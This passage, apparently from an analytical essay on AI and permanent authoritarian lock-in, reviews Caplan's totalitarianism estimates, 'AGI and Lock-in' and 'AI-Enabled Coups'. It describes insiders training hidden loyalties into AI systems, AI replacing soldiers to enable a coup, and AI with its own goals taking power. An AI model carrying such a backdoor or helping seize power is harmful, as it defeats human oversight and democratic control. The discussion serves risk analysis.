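4. A regime that could pick loyal successors forever, and had no freer countries to compare itself with or compete against, would have escaped both problems.

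Caplan thought future technology might solve the problem of succession through brain scans that expose secret sceptics, genetic screening for obedience, or life extension that lets a leader rule indefinitely. A world government would leave no other country to compare it with. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000, and repeated the figure in a 2008 Econlib post.

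Caplan's estimate depends heavily on whether a world government forms. It falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one is left. These figures imply that Caplan saw at most a 20% chance of the world's countries merging into one. They express his judgement rather than measurements, and he admits that they involve a lot of guesswork.

Caplan thought better surveillance was unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so it had little need for more information about the public. The danger to the regime came from doubters inside the party. On this view, repression would be no closer to permanent even if every government copied China's street cameras.

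Language models weaken this conclusion somewhat, because a ruler could use them to read officials' messages as well as the public's. That might expose some of the doubters Caplan imagined finding with brain scans. But a careful sceptic would write nothing down, and the Soviet leadership lacked more than information in 1985. Caplan himself says the leadership could have avoided collapse by considering only hardliners, but failed to make holding on to power its top priority.

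The historical evidence is also thin. Caplan notes that the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as roughly one observation. North Korea has lasted since 1948 and passed power from father to son twice, which suggests that a regime can manage succession for at least three generations without advanced technology. But its survival is not strong evidence of permanence, because some regimes might last that long by luck. A regime with a 4% chance of falling each year would have about a 4% chance of lasting 78 years, so one or two among dozens of dictatorships might do so.

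Most governments that buy surveillance AI are not trying to remake human nature. Caplan thinks ordinary authoritarian regimes face a much milder version of the problem, because many of them provide reasonable prosperity and can let their people see the outside world. Authoritarianism has historically been a durable form of government, but individual regimes still fall.

### Institutions run by AI

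*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, it would be possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen set of values for millions of years. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

To become permanent, an institution must first preserve its values exactly. It could store them in an AI system that understands them in detail, keep copies in many places and correct any errors in the data. Officials could then ask the system how the original values apply to a new case, whereas a written constitution leaves later generations to argue about its meaning.

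The institution's staff must also stay loyal to those values. AI systems could do all the work the institution needs to survive, including that of soldiers and police. Humans age, die and change their minds, while an institution can test an AI system thousands of times, reset it to an earlier version and have other copies check its decisions. If each copy makes a wrong decision 1% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three copies will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

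Finally, nobody else must be able to overthrow the institution. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most major powers agreed to set it up. It could then rebuild after local disasters and watch anyone who might threaten it.

Researchers estimated that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. They estimated that prices had fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade in the past. Another decade of decline in that range would cut the yearly cost to between about $300 and $15,000. They doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone this closely.

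The second step is the weakest, as the authors acknowledge. When they wrote, nobody knew how to make an advanced AI system reliably pursue the goals its owners intended. Voting and copying also protect only against errors that differ from one copy to another. If every copy shares a flaw that has a one in 1,000 chance of bringing down the institution each year, the institution's half-life is 693 years, however many copies it adds. An institution could reduce the risk by halting technological and philosophical progress, so that its systems rarely face new situations. That might work on Earth for a very long time, but the institution would also have to control everyone else's research.

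Finnveden and colleagues argue that lasting stability is feasible rather than likely, but they offer one reason to expect some eventually. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will enter one sooner or later. At 0.1% a year, the chance over 1,000 years would be about 63%. The conclusion follows only if such states have no exit and the yearly chance of entering them doesn't shrink. The state also need not be repressive, since people could use the same methods to protect human rights or democratic voting.

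The paper also cites evidence against giving succession too much weight. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators apparently lose power for reasons other than aging. Caplan could reply that totalitarian leaders are unusual, because Stalin and Mao faced no serious rivals.

### Taking power with AI

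An institution like this would first have to become dominant. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that coups have always needed many people to cooperate, or at least not resist. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse orders. If AI systems can replace them, a small group or even one person could seize power, including in an established democracy.

The group could get the AI it needs in several ways. A head of state could order the armed forces to deploy systems loyal to the leader rather than the law. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the government later buys. A company or agency with far better AI than anyone else could use it to plan a coup, break into computer networks or design weapons before others caught up.

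The argument holds only if AI can do this work, a few people control it, and others fail to notice or stop them in time. Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, suggested to Caplan that a lead in AI might give one country power over the rest. Caplan doubted that anyone would keep a breakthrough to themselves for long enough, because modern communications spread knowledge quickly. A lead of a few months might be enough for a coup inside one country, but keeping control of the whole world would probably require a much longer one.

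In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, a reader raised another difficulty for plotters. They would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and they could not easily use people to control those systems. If the systems had goals of their own, the plotters might be handing power to the AI. That would not reassure anyone else, but it means the plotters would have to be right the first time in assuming that their automated forces were loyal.

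A successful coup would not by itself make the new rulers' power permanent. They would still have to keep control of their AI systems, prevent a second coup by whoever maintains those systems, and deal with other countries.

### Why strong security states have fallen

East Germany's Stasi was one of the most thorough surveillance organisations in history, but it could not save the regime in 1989. On October 9, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig and the security forces held back. In Romania that December, the army changed sides. Iran's army declared itself neutral in February 1979, and the monarchy fell despite its notorious secret police, SAVAK. Syria's government survived more than a decade of civil war, then lost Damascus in December 2024, less than two weeks into a rebel offensive. Many of its soldiers had stopped fighting, and its Russian and Iranian allies did not rescue it.

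In all of these cases the regime knew it had enemies. It lost because the people or foreign protectors it relied on would not defend it. This supports Caplan's doubts about surveillance and explains why automated forces would be a bigger change than better cameras.

| What has brought regimes down | How AI might prevent it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | AI administrators never die, and can screen candidates for loyalty | A new leader may want to change the system |
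| Splits in the elite | Rulers need fewer generals and officials | Whoever controls the AI becomes the new elite |
| Soldiers refusing orders | Automated weapons replace them | People still build, repair and supply the weapons |
| Outside pressure | One power dominates, or the others become similar | Rivals obtain comparable AI |
| Technical failure | Copies, testing and backups | All copies may share the same flaw |

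The replies in the middle column depend on one another. Automated soldiers are of little use against a rival state with better ones, and dominance over rivals does not protect a ruler from engineers at home who can change the software. If a regime removes four sources of collapse but a fifth still carries a 0.5% yearly risk, it has an even chance of collapsing within about 138 years. To be permanent, it would have to remove nearly all of these sources and avoid creating new ones.

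Today's repressive governments are far from being able to make their rule permanent. They rely on human police, buy chips and software from abroad, and coexist with richer and freer countries. The arguments by Finnveden, Davidson and their colleagues concern AI that can replace those people, and are no reason to think that facial recognition or internet filtering alone could produce a permanent regime.

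### What early precedent adds

A leading state's example probably matters most for norms. Few rules on AI coercion exist yet, so early acts influence later ones, much as the first balls drawn from the urn in Pierson's account of path dependence change the odds of later draws. But a permissive norm mainly removes a penalty and leaves governments free to stop, so on its own it is the least binding form of lock-in.

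Governments that adopt AI for coercion early fund product development, train engineers, and set contract terms that later buyers may copy without much thought. This influence can last for decades, though independent courts and legislatures have shown that they can reverse it.

Precedent adds least to the lock-in of a regime, because a regime does not gain loyal automated forces or lose its rivals by copying other governments. It could still contribute indirectly in two ways. First, when a free country becomes repressive, Caplan's disillusioned officials have one fewer free country to compare with their own. Second, governments are now setting expectations about whom military AI obeys. If suppliers routinely accept any use that the government calls lawful, AI systems may have no independent check against a leader's plainly illegal orders. That precedent could matter more for regime lock-in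 than the spread of street cameras. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause does not authorise illegal orders, so much would depend on who decides what is lawful, and how quickly.

A rule should be easier to set before the tools are widespread. Pierson points out that an event that comes too late in a path-dependent process may have no effect, even if it would have had a large one earlier. San Francisco's ban fits this pattern, since its police had little to give up. So does Britain's rush to save its communications records once investigators relied on them. But legislators who act early know less about the harm, so they may ban the wrong thing or settle for vague language. Early rules are also easy to repeal, as in Virginia, because nobody depends on them yet. Late rules are still possible. Most countries banned landmines only after armies had used them for decades, when the injuries were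 impossible to ignore.

Legislators can make a surveillance power less likely to become permanent by giving it an expiry date. The American law behind the bulk collection of phone records was due to expire on June 1, 2015, so Congress had to vote on it less than a month after an appeals court ruled against the program. Congress had already renewed the power several times, usually with little difficulty, so an expiry date does not guarantee a reversal. But if legislators can't agree, a power with an expiry date ends, whereas an ordinary law would continue.
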